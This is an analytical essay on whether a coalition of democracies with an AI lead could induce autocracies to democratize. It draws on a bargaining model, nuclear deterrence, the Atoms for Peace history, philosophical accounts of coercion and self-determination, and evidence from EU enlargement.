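Suppose that *V* = 100, *r* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.3. These numbers, like the others used with the model below, are illustrative. The costs of refusing and the benefits must then add up to at least 60, or three-fifths of the value of office.

AI could raise the *B* + *C* required, because it could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse a cruel order. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could also find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. If AI repression raised *r* to 0.98, *B* + *C* would have to reach 68. Chip controls could therefore help the coalition in two ways, by making it worse for the ruler to refuse and by denying him the tools of repression.

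A ruler would lose far less by meeting the smaller demands. If a ruler who stopped competing with democracies still had an 85 percent chance of keeping office, the loss would be only 5. Giving up AI repression would lower the chance of keeping office from 98 to 90 percent, a loss of 8. On these numbers, a ruler would lose twelve times as much from Corr's democratic reforms as from the good behaviour abroad that Amodei asks for, though Corr thinks the reforms would not be much more to ask.

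*B* includes only what the ruler gains, so it may not be enormous even if AI brings the unimaginable benefits Corr expects. A cure for cancer might save millions of citizens but matter little to a president who cares mainly about staying in power. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, but a ruler who had lost an election couldn't spend it. A much longer life would benefit the ruler personally, though it would also make office more valuable to anyone who expected to hold it for life.

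Benefits to the population can still matter indirectly. Citizens who learn that their government has turned down cures and rapid growth may be angry enough to threaten it. If refusing lowered *r* from 0.9 to 0.7, the price would fall from 60 to 40. But citizens would have to know about the offer and believe it, and a government with effective censorship would try to prevent that.

The price also depends on what happens to rulers who lose office. So far the model has assumed that they get nothing, but an amnesty or a comfortable exile is worth something. Suppose a safe exit is worth 40 and the coalition guarantees it only to rulers who accept. A ruler with a 70 percent chance of losing office after democratization would value the guarantee at 28, and the price would fall from 60 to 32. The guarantee would probably cost the coalition less money than any other concession, but the ruler's victims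 would have to watch the person responsible go free.

Such guarantees are hard to enforce. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned and accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Staying in office isn't safe either. In January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in Caracas. In Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Downes says that kidnapping rival leaders while they are in office strikes him as "a bad idea if not illegal". Other autocrats may now think refusing is more dangerous, but they may also trust an American promise of safety less.

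The model treats the government as one person, which is a serious simplification. Generals, police chiefs and owners of favoured companies also stand to lose from free elections, and they may remove a ruler who accepts terms that protect no one else. In China the coalition would have to satisfy much of the leadership of a party with about 100 million members.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the threat

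Nuclear weapons could make the coalition's military threat useless against the autocracies that matter most. China, Russia and North Korea all have them, and all three would have to become democracies for the democratic peace to be universal. An army that could defeat theirs in a week would give the coalition little leverage if coalition leaders expected to lose several cities.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI would remove this protection. In *Situational Awareness*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers. He expects superintelligence to produce a comparable lead within a few years. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

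Amodei is less sure. He worries that powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. But he says only that democracies cannot be confident in their own deterrent against a country with such AI, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. The same uncertainty would constrain the coalition if it made the threats, because it would need to be confident that an adversary's deterrent no longer worked and could not test this.

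The coalition would also need to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose an adversary has 300 warheads and the coalition can stop each one with 99 percent probability, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is about 5 percent. To raise it to 97 percent, the coalition would have to stop each warhead with 99.99 percent probability. The outcomes may not be independent, since one successful cyberattack on a command system might disable the whole arsenal, but the coalition would then depend on that one attack working. President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations in 1953 that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. AI may eventually make this untrue, but a coalition leader who relied on that would risk the destruction of cities.

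The American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 offers some evidence of what a decisive weapon can achieve politically. Good Energy Collective's *State of Play* (2023) describes how Washington tried to use the monopoly to pressure the Soviet Union, for instance by stationing B-29 bombers within reach during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The Soviet Union did not hold free elections or give up control of eastern Europe, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. This is a weak test of the monopoly's leverage, because the United States never threatened to use the bomb if Stalin refused to give up power. However, a coalition of democracies might be just as reluctant to make such a threat.

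Nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion, but other countries can still cut off its access to chips, medicines and markets. With nuclear-armed autocracies, the coalition would therefore have to rely mostly on its offer and on isolation. If an autocracy expected AI to neutralize its arsenal, it might attack before that happened. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous".

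### Why rulers might not trust the coalition

Powerful states usually fail at coercion even when nobody doubts their strength. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that they succeed about a third of the time. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear threats meant to make an adversary do something succeed 30 percent of the time. Threats against dictators have an even worse record. Carothers (2003), in *Why Dictators Aren't Dominoes*, concludes from the preceding decades that force can oust dictators but that military threats "almost never do".

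These figures may understate what power achieves. A government that expects to give way will often do so before anyone threatens it, so most recorded threats are aimed at governments that have already decided to resist. But the coalition's targets would also be governments that had decided to resist, because the rest would have joined early.

Research on coercion offers two main explanations for these failures, and both concern what happens after the target gives in. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a government which yields to a strong state invites further demands, so it may resist to build a reputation for toughness. The strong state can reduce this resistance by demanding less or by compensating the target, which supports Amodei's combination of a modest demand with large benefits. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) argues that a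 threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. Greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable, because nobody could hold it to its word.

Cebul and his co-authors tested this on a representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied how strong China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The study surveyed ordinary Americans, not dictators, but distrust might matter even more to a dictator, who has more to lose from a broken promise.

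The idea is easy to add to the model. If *t* is the ruler's estimate of the chance that the coalition will keep its word, the condition becomes

*t*(*B* + *C*) ≥ (*r* − *d*)*V*.

Suppose *B* and *C* are both 40 and the price is 60. A ruler who puts *t* at 0.8 accepts, because 0.8 × 80 = 64, which is more than the price. Now suppose the coalition's lead grows, so that *C* rises to 60, but the ruler's trust falls to 0.55. The ruler now refuses, because 0.55 × 100 = 55, so the larger lead has made the offer less attractive even though the coalition is stronger.

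Past cases give rulers reason to doubt that complying will keep them safe from attack. In the 1990s Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, responded to the demands of UN weapons inspectors by complaining that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, the United States repeatedly assured him that it would not seek to overthrow him. But in 2011 it joined a military intervention against his government, and rebels killed him that October. Cebul and colleagues say only that Washington "arguably" broke its word, since the circumstances had changed, but that distinction is unlikely to reassure an autocrat considering a similar deal.

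Autocrats have reason to distrust the coalition's offer, because Amodei and Corr both want the coalition to follow the bargain by getting uncensored information to the autocracies' citizens, and they say so in essays that Chinese officials can read. If a ruler expects the deal to be followed by a campaign that cuts the ruler's chance of keeping office to 60 percent, the benefits the coalition must offer for even the modest bargain rise from 5 to 30. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by guaranteeing noninterference, but a coalition that honoured the guarantee would have to give up trying to democratize the countries that signed.

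### Chinese AI and divisions in the coalition

An offer gives the coalition leverage only to the extent that it improves on the alternatives. Suppose the coalition's package is worth 50 to the ruler of a smaller autocracy, and China offers one worth 40 with no political conditions. *B* is then 10. This is a realistic worry because the best Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the American frontier, and no government can take back a model that others have downloaded.

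Chips give the coalition more leverage than models do. China makes too few to meet its own demand, so it would struggle to equip other countries at scale. In January 2025 Amodei argued that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in whether the world became unipolar, with only the United States and its allies having the most powerful models, or bipolar, with China having them too (quoted in Norton 2025, a critical article). In a bipolar world, an autocracy that disliked the coalition's terms could turn to China instead. China is therefore the most important country to win over, but it has the least need for what the coalition offers.

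Some of AI's benefits are also hard to withhold. Amodei hopes that around half of AI's health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and many of those countries are autocracies. One of his examples, releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry malaria, would protect everyone in the area whatever their government had agreed to. A new drug is easier to withhold, but refusing it to sick people because they live under a dictator would be cruel, and the coalition's own voters might not accept it for long. The coalition's leverage would have to come more from things such as computing power and military protection, which it can supply to one country and deny to another.

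The members would also have to act together, but each would have reasons to make exceptions. When a company refuses to sell to an autocracy, it and its country lose money, while the whole coalition shares the political gain. If ten members stop selling and an eleventh continues, the ten lose money and the autocracy still gets what it wants. Several signatories of Pax Silica are autocracies, so they have little reason to help make access to AI a reward for holding elections.

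Americans disagree about the approach too. Some want to sell American chips and models as widely as possible so that the world depends on them. Amodei opposes selling chips to China, which he compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. His opponents' argument is reasonable for smaller countries, since a government that has never used American AI loses nothing if Washington withholds it. China's dependence might not last long enough to be useful, because China can build its own models and is trying to make its own chips.

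### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei calls his offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. Aschenbrenner also uses the nuclear precedent, which he describes as an exchange of peaceful technology for limits on weapons, backed by American military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work".

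The United States had made an earlier offer while it still had a nuclear monopoly, a position closer to the coalition's. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, governments would have given an international organization control of nuclear materials and of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, even though it didn't require Stalin to hold elections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others also blame secrecy, domestic politics and the wish to protect national sovereignty.

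Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, asked for much less. He proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity in "power-starved areas". Contributions could be small at first, and the plan could begin before countries agreed on worldwide inspections. The Soviet Union had to take part. Eisenhower promised never to propose that it "surrender what rightly belongs to it", and he set no conditions about elections or censorship. He admitted that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years before.

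Many governments accepted. By October 1956 the United States had negotiated cooperation agreements with 39 countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work the following year. In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series she co-wrote, Hatz describes the result as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. The bargain helped create lasting institutions and norms. But nuclear trade also spread the means of making bomb fuel, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

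The programme is good evidence that governments, including autocracies, will accept some limits in return for valuable technology, but little evidence that they will give up power, because nobody asked them to. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in the 1960s, when the Shah ruled as an autocrat. According to Good Energy Collective, the programme's real purposes were to strengthen alliances and counter Soviet influence, and an American government with those aims had little reason to insist on elections. The precedent fits Amodei's modest demand fairly well but barely supports Corr's.

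The later history is discouraging for a strategy that depends on superiority. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this account, the rivals agreed because neither had a decisive lead. Many weaker states also signed, even though the treaty let five countries keep their bombs, so unequal terms can work with small countries. The coalition might succeed with most autocracies on such terms and still fail with China.

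AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that affect the bargain. Power reactors mostly run on uranium far less enriched than a bomb needs, so inspectors can look for a physical difference between civilian and military material. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent and that verifying the safety of an advanced system is very hard. A model that designs medicines for a health ministry might also help the secret police read everyone's messages. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe that borrows Eisenhower's logic, would control the hardware instead. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict chips to countries that stayed out. Hatz and her co-author warn that such restrictions could deepen the divide between blocs and provoke an arms race.

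For the coalition, AI has the advantage of being easier to withdraw than a reactor, which stays where it was built whatever the government there does later. The coalition could keep its best models on its own computers, sell access to them as a service, and cut off access within minutes if a government broke the agreement. That would make the offer safer for the coalition but less attractive to the ruler, who would have to let hospitals, banks and perhaps the army depend on a foreign power that had said it hoped to see the regime end.

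## When a democratic transition under outside pressure counts as voluntary

A democratic transition is voluntary if a country's own people or rulers choose it without coercion from outside, and imposed if another state brings it about by force or the threat of force. The distinction matters for a coalition that values self-government, because it would be odd to spread self-government by taking the decision away from the people concerned. A ruler's choice to sign the coalition's bargain is not enough to make a transition voluntary, since a robbery victim also chooses to hand over a wallet. Some measures the coalition might use, such as withholding a medicine, fit neither definition well.

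### Offers, threats and the baseline

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped the modern debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, offers and threats have the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that." To tell them apart, Nozick compares them with a baseline, roughly the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, and an offer doesn't. For example, someone who refuses a robber may lose their life, which they would normally keep, while someone who refuses to buy a holiday just stays at home, as they would have anyway.

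Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen.

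The coalition's bargain has the same ambiguity. Suppose its AI finds a cure for a disease that kills 50,000 people a year in an autocracy, and the coalition will supply the cure only after free elections. If the baseline is a world without the cure, refusing leaves the country no worse off, so the proposal is an offer. If the coalition has a duty to share the cure, refusing leaves the country with 50,000 more deaths a year than it should have, so the proposal is a threat. When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The patients would presumably prefer to get the cure without conditions, so by his rule the coalition is threatening them.

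Whether the coalition has a duty to share depends on what it is withholding. If a dose of medicine costs a dollar to make and saves a life, the case for sharing it is strong. The coalition could reasonably charge a price that covers its research, but refusing to sell unless the buyer holds elections is harder to defend. Nobody has a comparable duty to supply a rival government with advanced chips, so demanding elections in exchange for chips is easier to justify.

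Some philosophers think an offer can be coercive even when the person making it owes the recipient nothing. Kiener's *Coercion* describes Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg calls this coercive because she has no acceptable alternative, even if the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation. On this view, the conditional cure is coercive under either baseline. But the view also makes very tempting offers suspect. The coalition's bargain might then become less free as its benefits grew, which seems wrong when the benefits are luxuries.

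### Chip controls and the stick

The coalition would also restrict what autocracies can do for themselves. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argues that such a restriction can make an offer coercive without any appeal to moral duties. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man and leaves him on an island where the only jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. The kidnapper offers him one of these jobs, and so does the island's other factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping. Both exploit him, but Zimmerman thinks that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the mainland jobs he would strongly prefer.

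By this test, the same cure offered on the same terms could be coercive for China but only a hard bargain for Chad, because Zimmerman counts only feasible alternatives. With enough chips, Chinese laboratories might have found the cure themselves, whereas Chad could not have found it even with the chips.

Even for China, the answer depends on how the controls work. Zimmerman distinguishes between failing to give people what they need and stopping them from getting it. An American refusal to sell American chips looks like the first, while pressure on other countries not to sell theirs looks like the second. Zimmerman is unsure about a similar case, in which someone takes back his own stolen car and then offers it to the thief in return for a disagreeable task. The coalition might say that it too is only keeping its own property.

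Amodei adds a military threat to the offer, and philosophers call such a mixture a "throffer". Hillel Steiner's test, which Stevens discusses in *Coercive Offers* (1988), compares three outcomes for the recipient: accepting, refusing, and never having received the proposal. In an offer, accepting is best and the other two are equal. In a throffer, accepting is best and refusing is worst. In a threat, never having received the proposal is best. Stevens thinks the test fails for offers that nobody wants, but that doesn't matter for proposals that a ruler accepts.

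Steiner's test also applies to the earlier model of a ruler's choice, in which remaining an autocrat was worth 90 and democratizing was worth 30. Accepting the proposal is worth 30 plus the benefits, refusing it is worth 90 minus the penalties, and receiving no proposal is worth 90.

| Benefits | Penalties | Accept | Refuse | No proposal | Steiner's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 | Offer |
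| 70 | 20 | 100 | 70 | 90 | Throffer |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 90 | Threat |
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 90 | Threat |

The ruler accepts all four packages, so acceptance alone doesn't show that he chose freely. The third package counts as a threat even though it offers large benefits. In the model, a bargain that works only because of military superiority is never voluntary for the ruler. If the benefits alone make up for his loss of power, the coalition doesn't need to threaten force. If they don't, and he accepts because of the threat, he ends up worse off than if the coalition had left him alone.

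### The ruler's consent and the people's

It may not matter much whether the ruler agrees freely. Police who order a kidnapper to release a hostage coerce the kidnapper, but that doesn't make the hostage's freedom worth less. If a government's authority comes from its citizens, an autocrat who rules without their consent has little standing to complain that the coalition acted without his.

A ruler can consent to a transition without his population, or the population without the ruler. A ruler might hold elections only because he fears an attack, while most of his subjects welcome them. Or he might willingly agree to a transition in exchange for a villa and an amnesty, and leave a population that wanted something else, perhaps a religious state or slower reform, with a constitution that foreigners chose. The second transition meets the definition of voluntary because the ruler chose it freely,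 but it is hard to call it self-determination.

Pressure on a ruler can also harm his subjects. When the coalition withholds the cure, the ruler can probably get treatment abroad, but his subjects can't. If the coalition owes the cure to anyone, it owes it to the patients, and withholding it would use their illness to put pressure on the ruler. In a passage about individuals who turn down new technology, Amodei writes that "I don't think it is ethically okay to coerce people". He can consistently favour coercing governments only if the coercion mostly spares the people they govern.

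### Mill on freedom that others provide

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that, as a general rule, a free country should not help another people overthrow its own rulers. His reason was that the only good test of whether a people is ready for free institutions is whether enough of its members will "brave labour and danger" to win them. Mill thought people learn to value freedom by fighting for it. If they receive it from others, it will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away.

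Mill allowed several exceptions to non-intervention. A country may intervene in self-defence, and after winning a defensive war it may refuse to make peace with a despot who would remain a threat. Neighbours may demand a compromise in a long, evenly balanced civil war. Above all, outsiders may help a people whose rulers depend on foreign arms. In 1849 Russian troops helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt that had seemed likely to succeed, and Mill thought Britain would have been right to declare that it would oppose them. He predicted that a country willing to enforce non-intervention in this way would soon lead "an alliance of free peoples". His alliance resembles the AI coalition, but it would only have stopped despots from helping each other put down revolts.

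Mill was writing about war, but his reasoning also applies to peaceful bargains. If a ruler holds elections in exchange for chips, the citizens haven't struggled for their freedom or learned from the struggle, even if the ruler agreed freely. Beyond his account of human character, Mill offered little evidence that such democracies collapse, so the claim has to be tested against the historical record. He also restricted the rule to "civilized" nations and held that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except to treatment that would prepare them to become one. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The exclusion is indefensible, and it shows how easily someone who believes in liberty can decide that other people aren't ready for it.

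### Walzer on self-determination without democracy

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1980) gives a reason for non-intervention that doesn't depend on whether the new democracy would last. He agrees that an undemocratic government may be illegitimate, and that its citizens may then rebel. But he argues that they also have a right not to rebel, whether from caution, habit or loyalty, and that an invading army takes that choice away. Foreigners seldom know enough about a country's history to judge how its people regard their government, so he thinks they should presume some "fit" between government and people unless its absence is "radically apparent".

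He recognizes three exceptions. Foreigners may help a nation that is fighting to leave a larger state, counter another power's intervention in a civil war, and stop massacre or enslavement. He extends the third exception to the expulsion of very large numbers of people, but not to ordinary oppression.

Nicaragua is his main historical example. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they broadened their alliance, which required them to make fairly explicit commitments about how they would govern. A foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and let the rescuer choose which rebels took power.

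Walzer also imagines a transition in which nobody gets hurt. In his example, Algeria's government is a brutal religious dictatorship, but it has deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use it. Most people would probably agree, and the example shows that a population's contentment after a transition doesn't prove that the transition was free. It is less convincing as a defence of dictatorship, because the chemical bypasses everyone's judgment, while offering a cure in return for elections does not. Amodei would also like people in autocracies to change their minds, but he proposes unblocking information, which they could still reject.

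Walzer's rule against intervention concerns military force. In a footnote he says he doesn't mean to exclude every use of "diplomatic and economic pressure", but he rejects "any external determination of domestic constitutional arrangements". The coalition's bargain could be either, depending on its terms. A trade agreement that rewards a government for releasing prisoners looks like pressure. But one that specifies an electoral system and a date for the vote comes close to determining the constitution from outside.

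### Rawls and Tesón on what autocracies are owed

The American political philosopher John Rawls would rule out even the friendly version of the bargain in some cases. *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999) describes "decent" peoples that are not liberal democracies. A decent people doesn't attack its neighbours, respects a short list of basic human rights, and consults its main social groups before making decisions. As Shang points out, it may still deny its members free expression, democratic participation, and an equal chance to hold office regardless of sex or religion. Rawls thinks liberal peoples should nonetheless treat it as an equal member "of good standing" and not use sanctions or force against it. He also thinks a liberal government should not pay such a people to become more liberal, though private citizens may raise money for the purpose.

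Rawls reaches these principles by imagining that representatives of different peoples choose rules for the world without knowing how large or powerful their own people is. In the 1993 essay that preceded the book, liberal peoples choose first and decent peoples second, and both arrive at the same rules. Foerster argues in *Decent Peace Stability and Justice* that Rawls mainly wants a reasonably peaceful, stable and just international system, rather than a wholly liberal world. If Rawls is right, universal democracy is not a proper aim of foreign policy. Peace might not require it either, if decent peoples refrain from aggression, but the record of peace between democracies can't show that they would.

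The philosopher Catherine Audard thinks Rawls's standards of toleration excuse too many limits on human rights. She also reports the opposite complaint from relativists, that he is imposing liberal ideas on everyone. A more practical difficulty is that Kazanistan, his own example of a decent people, is imaginary. Many real autocracies jail peaceful critics without a fair trial and would probably fail his test. The coalition could then press them on human rights, and in grave cases use force, but it would have to stop once they became decent, even if they were still far from holding free elections.

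Fernando Tesón, an Argentine-born legal philosopher, argues in *Humanitarian Intervention* (1988) that states have rights only because they protect the rights of individuals. In his view, a government that turns against its own people therefore loses its right to be left alone. Foreigners who help the victims do not violate anyone's self-determination, because the victims had no say in how they were governed. Tesón thinks people under tyranny often want help, and he considers intervention justified only if they welcome it.

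This is a good answer to anyone who equates the dictator's independence with the people's. But it gives the coalition only limited support, because Tesón reserves force for severe tyranny and requires the harm to be proportionate. An electoral autocracy such as Singapore would hardly qualify. Even where a ruler has lost the right to be left alone, the coalition doesn't necessarily gain a right to decide what comes next. Walzer asks his critics who would receive such a right. It would probably go to the officials of whichever states are strong enough to use it.

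### Consent that people cannot express

All these positions depend on what the people want, which is hard to find out in an autocracy. Citizens who could go to prison for criticizing the government may praise it to a pollster. That makes it hard for Tesón to show that they would welcome help, or for Walzer to show that they wouldn't.

Walzer replies that outsiders can learn something from how people behave even when they can't learn it from what people say. Soldiers and police come from families and villages, he writes, and they won't fight long for a regime without some social support. A government that survives a long rebellion must therefore have some support. Mill's test is similar, since a people that wants freedom enough should be able to defeat "merely domestic oppressors". Both inferences assume that repression needs many willing people. If AI removed that need, outsiders could not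 infer consent from a government's survival. This would weaken the case for leaving autocracies alone, although it would not reveal what their people wanted instead.

In 1990 the military rulers of Myanmar held an election, the opposition won about four-fifths of the seats, and the generals ignored the result. The vote was clear evidence that the public had not chosen military rule, but it did not show that people wanted foreign bombing or a constitution drafted abroad. People can want democracy without outside help, or want help in the form of money or radios but not an army.

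Evidence of what people want will usually be poor, so it makes sense to require more of it for outside actions that are harder to refuse or reverse. If the coalition is wrong about what people want, they can still turn down an offer, but they can't turn down an invasion.

### From example to invasion

The possible actions form a rough scale, according to how much of the decision the outsider takes over.

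| Outside action | What it involves | What remains for the country to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A democracy governs itself well | Whether to imitate it, and how |
| Open support | Public backing for reformers, uncensored news | Whether to listen |
| Conditional offer | Chips or investment in return for elections | Whether to accept, with no loss from refusing |
| Coercion without force | Sanctions, or withholding something owed | Whether to accept, at a cost that may fall on the public |
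| Covert aid | Secret money, intelligence or sabotage | Its response to events whose cause it doesn't know |
| Threat of force | Elections or an attack | Whether to risk war |
| Invasion | A foreign army removes the government | Whether to resist, and whatever the occupier leaves open |

Mill's general rule allows example and open support. Rawls would have governments stop at about the same point when dealing with decent peoples, while Walzer's footnote leaves room for some economic pressure. Tesón would allow even the invasion of a severe tyranny if its victims welcomed the invasion. Amodei's proposals range across the scale from channels of information to military pressure, and his support for disrupting autocracies "from the inside" belongs with covert aid.

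Covert aid is the hardest form of outside pressure to classify. Nozick's definition of coercion requires one party to communicate a claim to the other, so a secret operation doesn't coerce the ruler, who is told nothing. But the resulting transition is hardly voluntary, because citizens who join a movement without knowing that a foreign intelligence service funds it have not agreed to that service's part in their politics. Funding the same movement openly would leave them freer, even if it gave the government an excuse to call them traitors.

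The scale measures control, not harm, and the two can differ greatly. In the example above, withholding the cure for ten years would result in 500,000 deaths, far more than many invasions cause, and the coalition could do it without sending soldiers.

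## How often outside incentives and example have produced democracies

Democracies have often tried to reward, persuade or pressure other countries into democracy without invading them, though no government has yet offered another country advanced AI in return for free elections. The results range from central Europe, where ten formerly communist countries joined the European Union as democracies between 2004 and 2007, to Cuba, which has remained a one-party state through more than sixty years of American embargo.

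### The offer of EU membership

The EU raised its offer to the formerly communist countries in stages. In the early 1990s it offered modest aid and trade partnerships, then association agreements that gave access to its market. In 1993 it announced that they could become members if they met its conditions, which included stable democratic institutions. In 1997 it agreed to open negotiations with the most secure democracies among them and left the others waiting. A government that failed the conditions stayed outside but faced no extra punishment. By Steiner's test this was an offer, so the transitions it encouraged count as voluntary.

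In Slovakia the offer of EU membership worked through the voters. In 1997 the EU left the country out of the first round of membership talks because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar treated his opponents, while Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic went ahead. Mečiar didn't give in, but the election of September 1998 gave the opposition parties enough seats to replace him. Their government made the reforms, began negotiations in 2000 and took Slovakia into the EU in 2004. In terms of the earlier model of a ruler's choice, the EU didn't have to offer Mečiar enough to make him reform, because Slovak elections were still fair enough to remove him.

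Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, tested whether such cases were typical. They followed 36 post-communist and Mediterranean countries from 1988 to 2004 and graded the EU's offer to each country every year by the size of the reward and the credibility of the attached conditions. They compared the offer with the country's political rights four years later, using Freedom House ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 6. They also accounted for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours.

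Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's 2007 draft gives the estimates below, in points on that scale, relative to a country with no tangible EU offer. The first column compares all countries and years together. The second uses only changes within each country over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Estonia and Syria.

| EU offer | All countries and years | Change within a country |
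|---|---|---|
| Partnership, high credibility | 0.7 (not significant) | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Association, low credibility | 1.7 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Association, high credibility | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Membership, high credibility | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The within-country figure of 1.2 is the safer estimate, because the EU offered membership to countries that were already more promising. It is still a large effect, roughly the difference between ratings of 3 and 4. Smaller rewards did much less, and Schimmelfennig and Scholtz predicted that the EU's new policy for neighbours with no prospect of joining was "doomed to fail on average". Once membership is on offer, credibility adds only about a tenth of a point in this table, although they put great weight on it. Credibility matters more when they measure civil liberties instead of political rights,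 because only a highly credible offer of membership has a significant effect on civil liberties.

The EU's offer of membership helped new and incomplete democracies finish their reforms, and this result holds when Schimmelfennig and Scholtz leave out every country that Freedom House already rated Free. But communist governments fell in 1989 and 1990, several years before the EU offered membership to any of their countries. The offer therefore did not persuade an entrenched communist party to hold its first free election, which is what the AI coalition would have to do in China.

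An AI coalition would also have trouble matching the reward of EU membership. EU members get votes in EU decisions, subsidies, and the right of their citizens to live and work across the continent, and they can expect to keep these benefits permanently. Access to foreign AI models is closer to an association agreement than to membership. The EU's promises became more believable as negotiations advanced, because both sides would lose years of work by stopping. After France vetoed Britain's application in 1963, the EU did not break off accession negotiations with any country through at least 2007. An AI coalition could switch off its models within minutes without losing a similar investment.

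The coalition would have one advantage over the EU, because it could share AI with countries without giving them a vote. According to Theuns (2016), EU members have suffered from "enlargement fatigue" since about 2000, partly because they feared that decisions would be harder to make in a larger union. The coalition could therefore extend its offer to many more countries before its own members objected.

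The study also bears on Amodei's hope that rising living standards will tilt countries toward democracy. Countries with higher incomes and longer life expectancy were more democratic, and Schimmelfennig and Scholtz call this link as robust as the effect of a membership offer. However, estimates that compare each country with itself over time show no significant effect of either income or life expectancy. That may be because output collapsed across eastern Europe in the early 1990s, just as its countries were democratizing. Thirteen years is also a short time for prosperity to change a political system. Rising living standards may still promote democracy over several generations, but the coalition would then need to keep its lead for that long.

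### Leverage and ties to the West

In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way followed all 35 regimes that, between 1990 and 1995, let opposition parties compete for power but tilted the contest heavily in the government's favour. Daniel arap Moi, then president of Kenya, described this system when he said that politics was "not like football, deserving a level playing field". Because these regimes already allowed some competition, outside pressure could build on it.

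Levitsky and Way's *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005) separates a government's vulnerability to Western pressure from linkage, the density of a country's ties to the United States, the EU and the institutions they lead. It concludes that pressure and conditions were rarely enough alone, and that linkage contributed more consistently. Nearly all of the regimes in eastern Europe and the Americas, where ties were densest, had democratized by 2004. Where ties were weak, the outcome depended on the strength of the ruling party and the state. Well-organized governments survived, and badly organized ones often fell but seldom gave way to democracy.

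Ties matter because they give powerful people inside a country something to lose. In 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved congress and the courts, and business leaders and officers who feared for the country's standing with Washington turned against him within days. Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras later won a second term that the constitution forbade, in a vote marred by irregularities. Honduras had close ties to the United States, but they put no pressure on Hernández once Washington stopped caring how he governed. According to Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), the Trump administration stayed silent, and the Honduran elite saw little reason to break with him.

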